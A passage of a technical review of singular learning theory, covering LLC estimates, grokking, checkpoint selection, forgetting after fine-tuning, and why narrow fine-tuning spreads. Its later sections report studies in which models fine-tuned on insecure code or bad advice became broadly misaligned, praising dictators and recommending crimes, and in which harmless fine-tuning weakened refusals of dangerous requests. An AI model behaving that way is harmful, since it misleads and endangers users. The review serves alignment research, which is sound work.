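Grokking can be used to test whether training moves towards simpler solutions. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later suddenly learns the general rule. The standard task is modular addition, in which 50 + 5 equals 2 when the modulus is 53. Because the training loss is close to zero both before and after the change, the predicted preference for a low LLC might explain why the network moves on from memorising.

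Cullen and colleagues derived LLC formulas for a two-layer network with K hidden units that each square their input. For the general rule with modulus p, they obtained ½K(3p − 1) if the solution has no special structure. As predicted, the estimated LLC in trained networks grew linearly with both p and K.

This support is weaker than it seems, because counting parameters predicts almost the same lines. The network has 3pK parameters. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, half of that is 81,408, while the formula gives 80,896. The researchers also tested only whether the lines were straight, not whether their slopes were right, because they treat the absolute values as dependent on the estimator.

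The formulas don't show that the general rule is simpler, either. For memorisation, the LLC is at most ½pK, or 27,136 in the same network, which is well below the general rule's 80,896. The two values are not really comparable, because the memorisation formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the second. The general rule's LLC would fall if it used fewer hidden units, but it would have to use no more than about a third of them to get below 27,136. The claim that grokking leads to a simpler solution therefore rests on the measurements.

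Those measurements do change in the predicted direction. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed, even though it was estimated from training data alone. The Hessian trace, an ordinary measure of curvature, followed nearly the same path until the end of the transition, so the LLC added little information during grokking itself. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise.

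Lakkapragada tried to predict when grokking happens. He adapted a law from chemistry and proposed that the time until a network groks depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. Of the 500 networks he trained, 168 grokked. The relation had the slope he expected, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of another small model, whose solutions change several times during training, the slope had the wrong sign, and the sign reversed when he used a different method to detect the changes. He called that test inconclusive.

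The idea was probably flawed from the start. *How to explain grokking* (2024) applies a more standard version of the chemical law, in which the rate of change is proportional to

exp(−b(F₁ − F₀)).

Here F₀ is the free energy of the starting state, F₁ is the free energy at the barrier, and b depends on the noise. The expected wait does not depend on the free energy of the final state. If b is 1, raising the barrier height, F₁ − F₀, from 5 to 20 makes the wait about 3.3 million times longer. On this account, extra training data speed up grokking because fewer memorising solutions fit them, which raises F₀ and lowers the barrier. Comparing the LLCs of two solutions can at best show which one training would be more likely to reach if it had unlimited time.

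### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob accepts the Bayesian approach but doubts that singularities explain the measurements. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he argues that almost any small change to a loss function bends a flat direction slightly, so the exact LLC of a realistic network may be close to that of a regular model. The exception is the effect of symmetries built into the architecture, which he considers small. In the worst case, a network would also need a number of data points exponential in some power of its parameter count before the formula became accurate. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so he turns to two examples.

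The first is modular addition with a squared-error loss, where he says experiments confirm the exact predictions of mean-field theory. To leading order, each hidden neuron draws its incoming weights at random from one fixed distribution, and the network gets the right answer because the errors of many neurons average out. The free energy behaves as if each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom. One can calculate that number only by numerical integration, and it need not be rational, whereas an LLC must be. No single low-loss basin dominates the posterior. He concludes that SLT fails even at first order, because it does not predict how the LLC estimate scales, even up to a constant factor.

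A fixed contribution per neuron also makes the estimated LLC grow linearly with the network's width, so the experiment by Cullen and colleagues cannot distinguish the two theories. The slope might distinguish them. Their formula predicts a slope of 79 per hidden unit when p is 53, but testing that would require an estimator with a reliable absolute scale.

Vaintrob's other example is the approximation of a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. This resembles LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains two small matrices in place of a full weight matrix. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. SLT gives a clear answer when some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob says that in trained networks the i-th singular value falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the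 hundredth value is 0.1585 and the next is 0.1579, so there is no obvious point at which to start treating values as zero. He reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong free energy and even the wrong power law.

Of the two examples, this one is the bigger problem for applying the theory to fine-tuning, although it is a simplified model and he leaves out much of the mathematics. It is also consistent with the table of sampler settings above. When directions range smoothly from steep to nearly flat, how many of them count depends on the amount of data, and no single LLC describes the solution at every scale.

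Vaintrob still thinks highly of much of the experimental work. He and Nina Panickssery had found that LLC estimates track the description length of the learned algorithm, in both memorising and generalising networks. In his view, such results are measurements from statistical physics that would remain useful even if the theory of singularities turned out not to explain them. This is a reasonable reading of most of the evidence so far.

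### Skalse's objection and a reply

Joar Skalse's criticism would apply even if training were perfectly Bayesian. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), he doubts the theory's significance, above all as an explanation of generalisation. A preference for solutions with a low LLC helps with new inputs only if those solutions suit the real world, and the theory does not explain why they should. Lau and colleagues built a lookup table that a Bayesian learner preferred to an easily described function, which is a small example of the problem.

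By another of Watanabe's theorems, the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner on new data is about λ/n, or 0.002 with an LLC of 20 and 10,000 examples. The theorem applies to large data sets and assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Safety questions about fine-tuning, however, are usually about inputs that the training set did not cover.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* agrees that there is a gap between what people want to know, such as how networks generalise from limited data, and what the theory currently provides. It defends the field's scope more than its present results, arguing that Skalse's preferred explanation also concerns singular models and so could count as part of the same field, and that researchers could study how it relates to the learning coefficient.

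### What carries over to fine-tuning

The gap between SGD and Bayesian learning probably matters more in fine-tuning than in these experiments. Unlike a posterior, which weighs all solutions at once, SGD can only reach a solution by moving through the ones in between. Cullen and colleagues note that noisy SGD often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior, but they treat the full connection as an open question. In their experiments, SGD had 100,000 passes through the data to find a simpler solution. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes with a low learning rate, so it may stop long before crossing a barrier that a longer run would cross.

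A fine-tuned model is also rarely at a minimum of its loss, and the standard definition of the LLC applies only at a minimum. If the loss can still fall, the sampler drifts towards lower loss and the estimate comes out too low. With 10,000 examples and Watanabe's temperature, a drift that lowers the average loss by 0.01 reduces the estimate by about 11, more than half of the LLC gap of 20 used in the earlier examples. Stronger localisation (a larger γ) reduces the drift but also hides more of the gentle directions. Hoogland and colleagues used it to obtain stable estimates throughout training, though they describe the method's success away from minima as surprising and unexplained.

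LLC estimates still depend too much on the settings to support some predictions, such as how many fine-tuning examples a model needs. In the earlier example of a switch from a crude to a refined solution, doubling the LLC gap from 20 to 40 would move the switch from about 19,800 data points to about 42,600. Changing nβ alone can halve a direction's contribution, as the table above shows.

Predictions about order and direction are more reliable. A researcher who keeps the architecture, data and sampler settings the same can reasonably predict that one checkpoint will have a higher LLC than another, or that the LLC will fall during a certain stage. Rough comparisons of size are also possible if the difference is large compared with the sampler's known biases. Comparisons between architectures are not reliable. In a side experiment, Lakkapragada found that a wide network that memorised its task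 had a lower LLC than a compact one that had learned the rule.

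## Choosing a pretrained checkpoint for fine-tuning

A developer with several checkpoints of a pretrained model may want to predict which will perform best after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning them all. This only requires ranking similar models, and LLC estimates can be more reliable for ranking than for absolute values. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (Munn and Wei, 2024) proposes choosing the checkpoint with the lowest free energy.

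### The free energy of a checkpoint

Munn and Wei start from the idea that a checkpoint w* is easy to adapt if many nearby weights do well on the new task. Let m be the number of fine-tuning examples, and let K¹(w) be the excess loss on the new task, meaning the gap between the expected loss of the weights w and the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. The downstream free energy of the checkpoint is

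F¹(w*) = −log ∫ exp(−m K¹(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral covers only weights within a fixed distance of w*. To leading order it equals m K¹ + λ¹ log m, where K¹ is now the excess loss of the best weights in that neighbourhood and λ¹ is the LLC on the new task. The restriction to a neighbourhood partly deals with the problem that fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. It does so crudely, because with a flat prior a good solution at the edge of the neighbourhood counts as much as one right next to w*.

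Calculating F¹ requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer may not have during pretraining. Munn and Wei therefore use the free energy on the pretraining data as a substitute, and justify it with a bound:

K¹ + λ¹ (log m)/m ≤ M K⁰ + D + λ⁰ (log m)/m.

K⁰ and λ⁰ are the checkpoint's excess loss and LLC on the pretraining data. M is the largest factor by which any input-output pair is more probable in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining data. D measures how much the correct outputs for a given input differ between the two datasets. Since M and D are the same for every checkpoint, a developer who knows M can rank checkpoints using only their K⁰ and λ⁰.

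Munn and Wei assume the half of the bound that involves the LLC, which is that λ¹ is no larger than λ⁰. They derive the other half, K¹ ≤ M K⁰ + D, but the derivation has a gap. It treats the log of the ratio between an output's true probability and the checkpoint's probability as if it were never negative, but it is negative for any output to which the checkpoint assigns too high a probability. Suppose two outputs are equally common in pretraining, the checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuning data contain only the second. Then K¹ is 2.30, but M is 2, K⁰ is 0.51 and D is 0.69, so the claimed upper limit is only 1.71.

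The derivation does work when the inputs change but the correct output for each input stays the same. Then D is zero, and if the checkpoint also fits the pretraining data perfectly, the assumption about the LLC follows too. But instruction tuning is meant to change the outputs.

In *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) develop a theory of how the LLC of a fine-tuning task depends on the pretrained model. They study LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns an update to them. They approximate the pretrained network as linear in the update and examine which updates change its output on the data. This depends on the signals that reach the adapted layer and on how strongly the network's output responds to changes there. For example, if the data never activate one of the layer's inputs, the part of the update that multiplies that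 input has no effect and adds nothing to the LLC. In experiments on small networks and transformers, Ferry and colleagues found large differences between layers. Their result makes it harder to rely on a single LLC from pretraining, because the same frozen network can give different LLCs depending on the task and the layer. They do not predict which checkpoint will adapt best.

### How different the two data sets may be

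Even where the bound holds, a large M makes the LLC irrelevant. Suppose one checkpoint has a higher excess loss on the pretraining data than another, by ΔK, and a lower LLC, by Δλ. Ranking by the bound favours the simpler checkpoint only when

m / log m < Δλ / (M ΔK).

Munn and Wei work out M for inputs that are normally distributed in both data sets. The table applies their formula to a pretraining distribution with standard deviation 2 and a fine-tuning distribution with standard deviation 1. As in earlier examples, the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 20.

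| Distance between the two means | M | Simpler checkpoint preferred up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | about 9,100 examples |
| 3 | 9 | about 1,650 examples |
| 6 | 807 | never |

For text, M is likely to be extremely large. If each of the 100 tokens in an answer is twice as likely in the fine-tuning data as in the pretraining data, the whole answer is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. The criterion then amounts to choosing the checkpoint with the lowest pretraining loss, which is what developers would do anyway. Munn and Wei notice this limit and suggest that it may justify the usual practice. Developers could still use the LLC to choose between checkpoints with equal pretraining loss.

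At the other extreme, they note that M is infinite if a model is pretrained only on pictures of horses and then fine-tuned only on pictures of cars. To address this, they pretrain on many more classes than they use for fine-tuning. But in their experiments they fine-tune on classes the model has never seen, so M is strictly infinite there too. The experimental results therefore have to be judged without support from the theory.

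### Experiments on image classifiers

Munn and Wei trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 64 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 collection of small pictures. They used 17 settings of learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much each step carries over from earlier ones), with five random seeds for each setting. They then gave each of the 85 networks a new output layer and fine-tuned it for 100 steps on other classes. One test used 20 new classes with 480 training pictures each. The other averaged over many small tasks with five classes and five pictures per class.

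The table shows how accuracy after fine-tuning correlated with three measures taken on the pretrained network. Neural collapse measures how tightly the network clusters pictures of the same class, and geometric complexity measures how sharply its internal features vary with the input. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower scores went perfectly with higher accuracy.

| Measure before fine-tuning | Correlation, 20 classes | Correlation, few pictures |
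|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

Free energy did best in both tests, although its lead over geometric complexity was small in the first. Pretraining loss helped little because it often converged to similar values for networks that later adapted differently. A VGG-16 network trained on a different image collection showed the same pattern.

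These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the LLC's contribution. The free energy estimate is the pretraining loss times the number of pictures, plus the complexity term. With 38,400 pictures, a loss difference of 0.01 changes the total as much as an LLC difference of about 36. Small differences in loss could therefore account for part of the correlation.

Large learning rates and small batches were already known to improve transfer to new tasks, and Lau and colleagues had found that they also lower the LLC. Both effects could have a common cause. A more demanding test would compare checkpoints that differ in free energy for reasons other than these settings. All the tasks were image classification, so the results are not direct evidence about instruction tuning. Munn and Wei also acknowledge that their theory covers accuracy after fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning is Bayesian.

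### The case for flatness

The comparison omits the Hessian trace, the most obvious simpler competitor, even though it had already worked for language models. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text whose true probabilities they knew, so they could tell when a model had nearly reached the lowest possible loss. Among models that had, those with a smaller Hessian trace did better on later tasks. These tasks were classification rather than instruction tuning, but the experiment controlled for pretraining loss more tightly than the one on images.

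Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, went further by making models flatter and then instruction-tuning them. They continued pretraining OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens, once with the standard optimiser and once with sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, the second method looks for a nearby change to the weights that raises the loss and then trains the model to withstand it. Before fine-tuning, the flatter model scored slightly worse on average across benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2. After instruction tuning on Tülu 3 data, though, it had lost 35 per cent less of its earlier ability than the other model. It lost 31 per cent less after training on mathematics, but no less after training on text about music.

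Watts and colleagues explain the benefit with a standard approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance s in a direction where the pretraining loss has curvature κ, the loss rises by about ½κs², so halving the curvature halves the increase for the same move. In their smaller models, the formula usually overestimated the increase, especially after long pretraining, so it worked better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

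The exact LLC leaves out this effect of curvature because it counts steep and gentle directions equally. Moving a weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 if the steepness is 10 but by only 0.001 if the steepness is 0.1, and the LLC is the same in both cases. Curvature may well predict forgetting better than the LLC when the weights move only a little. Practical LLC estimates do respond to steepness, but if they are useful for that reason, their usefulness does not come from the theory of singularities. Watts and colleagues also found that higher learning rates during pretraining reduced forgetting. Munn and Wei raised the learning rate to lower the free energy, so this finding does not favour either explanation.

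### Do mature parts of a network resist change?

Murfet made a different prediction in the 2024 exchange with Greenblatt. He had observed that the LLC of many network components rises and then falls, and he expected these components to be more resistant to change by further training after the fall. He compared this to the way brain development prunes connections. He also suggested that this resistance might explain why instruction tuning and RLHF seem to make only shallow changes.

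The free energy formula does not clearly imply Murfet's prediction. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights leave the old loss almost unchanged, which might make it easier for a component to learn something new without losing its old function. Munn and Wei argue that, at equal loss, a checkpoint with a lower LLC adapts better. Both predictions can be true if some components stay fixed while the rest of the network adapts, but anyone testing Murfet's would have to define "resistant", which could mean that the weights move less, that the component's function changes less, or that old abilities survive better.

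In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared instruction-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower on an instruction-following test, and about 2 per cent lower on a reasoning test, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

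Springer and colleagues propose that models pretrained for longer are harder to fine-tune because they are more fragile, not because they are more rigid. In controlled experiments with small models, random noise of a fixed size did more damage to a model's existing abilities the longer the model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

Springer and colleagues reproduce this in a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task from strongest to weakest. If the network has d inputs and the noise in each weight has standard deviation s, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

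2ds²σ − σ².

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of learning the feature. With 100 inputs and noise of 0.05, learning any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the noisy network worse. The LLC would rise over the same period. A formula by Aoyagi and Watanabe, which Ferry and colleagues build on, gives a network of this kind with 100 hidden units an LLC of 3,750 when its output is always zero and 5,000 when it has learned every feature.

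This fits with Urdshals and colleagues' finding that the LLC of Pythia models rose during pretraining while the models became harder to compress. It does not test Murfet's prediction, which applies only after the LLC falls. A link between the LLC and fragility is also not very surprising, since the estimator measures how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights.

Something like a fall may occur in language models, though. According to *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025), the loss landscape sharpened early in pretraining and then flattened considerably, especially in larger models. But this result is about curvature along the direction in which training moved the whole model, rather than the LLC of a component. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the direction of later fine-tuning kept increasing with more pretraining.

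### Returning to pretrained behaviour

Other experiments test how easily fine-tuning can be undone. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forwards), and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Going backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For one model the losses were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but in some cases the difference was below 0.001. Part of the difference could reflect how predictable the two sets of answers were, since a model reaches a lower loss on more predictable text.

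Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the safe or positive examples began the second stage with better scores, but their scores dropped faster before the decline slowed. The initial drop was faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining. These results are consistent with Murfet's suspicion that fine-tuning is shallow, but they do not show that the persistent behaviour depends on components whose LLC has fallen.

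Ji and colleagues offer an explanation based only on the amount of data. They treat a language model as a compressor of all its training data and derive that a disturbance changes the model's fit to each data set in inverse proportion to that set's size. If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the fine-tuning set, the fit to the fine-tuning set changes about a million times as much as the fit to the pretraining set. The derivation assumes that the model trains on all the data together, so it does not account for the order of training.

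In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found that the order of training data affected how much their models forgot. They pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on web text, trained it on text about music, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. In some runs, they mixed part of the music text into pretraining. After each model had trained on music until it stopped improving, the losses on music were almost the same, but models that had seen more music in pretraining forgot less of it during the chemistry stage. Even when the total amount of music text was fixed, moving some of it into pretraining improved retention. Early exposure also helped when instruction tuning replaced the music stage, and the benefit also appeared in models with a billion parameters.

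An LLC estimate could add information when checkpoints have the same loss but differ in durability. Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a model store the skill in specialised features that later training disturbs less. Feng, Springer, Ji and their colleagues do not appear to have measured LLCs. Their results count against the simple claim that longer training makes a whole model rigid, but they don't test Murfet's narrower prediction about components.

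### Against the four criteria

Munn and Wei's prediction could have failed, since free energy might have been unrelated to accuracy or related in the opposite direction. Free energy predicted accuracy better than pretraining loss and two other measures did, though nobody has compared it with the Hessian trace on the same checkpoints. The prediction doesn't meet the timing requirement, because it appeared in the same paper as its confirmation and earlier work had already linked the same training settings to better transfer. Nor was it tested on a fine-tuned language model, as required. Urdshals and colleagues have estimated LLCs for language models far larger than ResNet-18, so the compute needed for estimation isn't the only obstacle.

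Murfet, by contrast, stated his prediction publicly before anyone had tested it, which is rare in this field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes most LLC evidence as retrospective and notes that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. But Murfet did not specify which components would resist, how much or by what measure, so a failed test would be easy to explain away. No experiment has yet compared his prediction with simpler measures or tried it on a fine-tuned language model. Flatness has already passed a test on a fine-tuned language model, in the instruction-tuning experiment by Watts and colleagues.

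## Why narrow fine-tuning has broad side effects

A theory of generalisation ought to explain two surprising results of supervised fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, and training it on harmless examples can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. No SLT researcher appears to have predicted either. The free energy formula suggests an explanation for the first, but researchers with rival explanations have made more specific predictions and tested them.

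### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. The size of the effect depends on the questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

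In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. But of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. Training on bad medical or financial advice produces the effect in much smaller models.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fine-tuning data sets on eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. This matters for SLT because a free energy comparison requires two well-defined solutions, and "broadly misaligned" may describe several solutions.

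### Evidence of a sudden switch

Turner and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with rank-one adapters, the smallest form of LoRA, which update a weight matrix by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), these adapters learned the direction responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. A Bayesian phase transition could look like this, but so could multi-component learning, since the adapter has to learn the column and the row together, like the two weights in the earlier example.

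The switch may also be hard to reproduce. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Every few steps, they measured how sharply the adapter's path through weight space turned. They saw a sharp turn at about step 200 of the first phase and only irregular oscillations later, and the turn did not coincide with the rise in misalignment. This is weak evidence against a transition, because they appear to have compared the path of a rank-one adapter with misalignment rates from a larger adapter. Nadaf also points out that they give no baseline for how much an adapter's path turns by chance.

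They also found that 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model and protect it against later bad advice, but the protection disappeared when they made the sound answers as short as the risky ones. An apparently durable change in a model can therefore depend on something as superficial as answer length.

### Two solutions that fit the same data

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn a narrow solution, which gives bad advice only about medicine, or a general one, which gives bad advice about everything. Since every training example is medical, both can fit the data equally well. The general solution is plausibly simpler, because it does not have to tell medical questions from others. If its LLC is lower by 1, a Bayesian learner with 6,000 examples favours it by 6,000 to 1.

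A 2026 result by Soligo and colleagues seems to fit this explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. If "stable" means random changes to the weights barely raise the loss, stability is close to what an LLC estimate measures.

However, the forum post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss on the narrow training set. A Bayesian learner could therefore prefer the general solution even if it had a somewhat higher LLC than the narrow one. With 6,000 examples, a loss advantage of 0.01 lowers the free energy by 60, as much as an LLC advantage of 6.9 would.

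Efficiency raises a similar problem. If the general solution is more efficient because it requires a smaller change to the weights, the formula includes that advantage only in its constant terms. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centered on the pretrained weights with standard deviation s, and the narrow solution is 10s away while the general one is 8s away. This difference in distance lowers the general solution's free energy by 18 relative to the narrow one's, about as much as an LLC gap of 2 would.

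The two solutions may not be separate. If both fit the medical examples equally well, gradual weight changes may lead from one to the other without ever raising the training loss. Both would then belong to a single flat region, and comparing their free energies would require drawing an arbitrary boundary between them.

### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints give a clue about which solution is more complex. The models that became broadly misaligned did so after learning most of the narrow task. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 code examples in 43 steps and looked for the last checkpoint at which it was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. In the runs that later became misaligned, the models had made an average of 93 per cent of their eventual progress on the coding task by that checkpoint. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1,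 it came at step 8, after 1,024 examples.

Under the free energy formula, adding data can cause a switch from the narrow solution to the general one only if the general solution fits better and is more complex. If its loss per example were 0.01 lower, a switch at 1,024 examples would require its local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures complexity, to be about 1.5 higher.

A supporter of SLT could reply that training is not the same as sampling from a posterior, and that networks can move towards simpler solutions after the loss has levelled off, as in grokking. This is reasonable, but it requires the general solution to be the simpler one. The theory can therefore accommodate late misalignment in two incompatible ways, and it could have accommodated early misalignment too.

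The late onset is uncertain because sampled answers may not show small changes. Nadaf compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as educational. In 69 per cent of 75 prompt groups, the step without the educational framing shifted probability further towards misaligned answers. The difference was small, and sampled answers still did not show it after 375 steps.

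### What an LLC comparison would test

To test the SLT explanation directly, researchers would train one model to the narrow solution and another to the general one, then estimate both LLCs on the narrow data with identical sampler settings. Cullen and colleagues made a similar comparison in their work on grokking. The explanation would gain support if, at equal loss, the general solution had the lower LLC where misalignment spreads but not where it stays narrow, as with the security-course version of the code. It would fail if the narrow solution had the lower LLC at equal loss and misalignment spread anyway, unless the general solution was close enough to the starting weights to explain why training favored it.

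Nobody appears to have published this comparison. The closest work is Nadaf's measurements on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf identified eight directions in weight space along which three misaligned versions of the model had moved, then measured how fast the original model's predictions changed along each. The change grew as the distance to the power 2.001 along these directions and 2.002 along random ones. A regular model gives an exponent of 2, and a higher exponent would indicate an unusually flat direction. Nadaf concludes that there is no flat direction along which the model could become misaligned with little change in its predictions.

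That conclusion is too strong, because Nadaf tested the directions one at a time, which can miss flat combinations of them. For example, the loss (w₁ − w₂)² grows quadratically if either weight moves away from zero alone, but stays at zero if both change by the same amount. The measurements also describe the model before fine-tuning, and they use its predictions on a fixed pool of reference text instead of its loss on bad advice. They don't show whether the narrow or the general solution has the lower LLC.

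Nadaf also estimated an LLC restricted to the eight directions. With an exponent of 2 in each direction, it should have been 4, but the estimate was 0.0006 because the pull towards the starting point was far stronger than the curvature. With a pull that strong, each direction contributes in proportion to its curvature, so the estimate is a rescaled measure of total curvature. Compared with random directions, the estimate was about ten times higher and the total curvature, measured separately, was about seven times higher, although Nadaf used different settings for the two LLC estimates.

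### Rival explanations

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues found that broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell in most of their runs. They then tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one data set, but none produced a solution with the same loss and less misalignment. There may be no such solution nearby, or ordinary training may always reach the same solution, which a strong preference for low free energy would also produce. The search therefore cannot distinguish SLT's explanation from one based on training loss alone.

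Other researchers explain these side effects through the geometry of the model's internal features. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that bad training examples lie close to a harmful direction in the model's representations, so training on them also pushes the model's other answers in that direction.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a similar idea to predict which prompts a fine-tuned model would answer badly. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Then they measured how far each test prompt's activations were from this average. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, prompts closer to the training data got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with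 −0.07 for the original models.

The −0.73 makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer of each network. For three of the four data sets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, so a simpler measure might have done nearly as well. But the insecure-code data did not have this problem, and the pattern held across many layers. Changing only the format of the examples, from advice to code or from code to advice, lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5 per cent on average.

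These findings pose a problem for the SLT explanation. If misalignment fades gradually with distance from the training data, there may be no clearly separate narrow and general solutions to compare. This resembles Greenblatt's objection that important behaviours change in many small steps.

The strongest causal evidence comes from Nadaf's work on how a model represents the writer of a text. Nadaf gave the unmodified Qwen model the same answers twice, once after describing the writer as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences for medicine, finance, sport and code lay largely in the same few directions, which Nadaf calls a persona subspace. On this account, the model already represents what kind of person is writing, and bad examples in one field shift that representation in every field.

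Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace either from the activations at every step or from the weight gradient. The second method prevented the weights from changing along those directions.

| What Nadaf removed during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% |
| The persona subspace, from the activations | 0.0% |
| A random subspace of the same size, from the activations | 27.5% |
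| Nothing (comparison run for the gradient test) | 26.7% |
| The persona subspace, from the weight gradient | 26.6% |

The contrast with the random subspace is convincing, but the intervention also stopped the model from giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf therefore cannot tell whether the intervention removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to write as a bad author at all.

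The gradient result shows that the weights need not change along the directions that matter in the activations. An LLC describes the geometry of the weights, so researchers cannot infer it from a persona subspace. Both explanations could still be true. An existing representation of the author may make the general solution easy to reach, and a low LLC may measure that ease. In that case, the LLC would be useful mainly if researchers could use it to predict which data sets will activate the persona.

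Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. When they prompted a model to play a bad character, its answers did not follow the distance pattern. They also extracted the direction associated with misalignment from models trained on different data. The directions from the models trained on medical advice and on insecure code were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.04, where 1 means identical.

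Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of data. Nadaf found a shared direction in three fine-tuned models, but all three had been trained on advice. The three small Qwen models in Haseeb and Tahir (2026), *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, were also trained on advice. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in all three Qwen models. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's cut misaligned answers from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the finance model and by smaller amounts in the other two, although the test used only nine prompts. Heads like these would be a natural place to try Murfet's proposal to estimate the LLC for one part of a network.

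### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless material, such as maths problems, can make a model more willing to comply with dangerous requests. This is puzzling because safety seems to depend on a small share of a model's weights, and a change in a random direction would hardly affect them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain it by the curvature of the loss. (This is a different Springer from the one who led the study of overtrained models.)

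They assume that the model starts out with exactly the ideal distribution of answers for some safety skill. A small change Δ in the weights then does damage of about

½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix for that skill. The damage is large only if Δ points along directions in which F is large. For a random change of length η in a model with N weights, the expected damage is η²/(2N) times the sum of F's eigenvalues, which is negligible if N is in the billions and only a few eigenvalues are large.

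Fine-tuning does not move the weights at random, however. Springer and colleagues prove that it will do damage under three conditions:

1. The safety skill is sensitive to changes in only a few directions.
2. The first fine-tuning step hardly moves the weights in those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later steps towards them.

An example with two weights, u and v, shows how fine-tuning can turn towards a direction that affects safety. Suppose safety depends on v but not on u, both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning minimises −u + uv. The first step changes only u, but once u is positive, lowering v also lowers the loss, so v starts to fall. After a short time t, u is about t and v is about −t²/2. If the damage to safety is 50v², it is about 12.5t⁴, or 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4.

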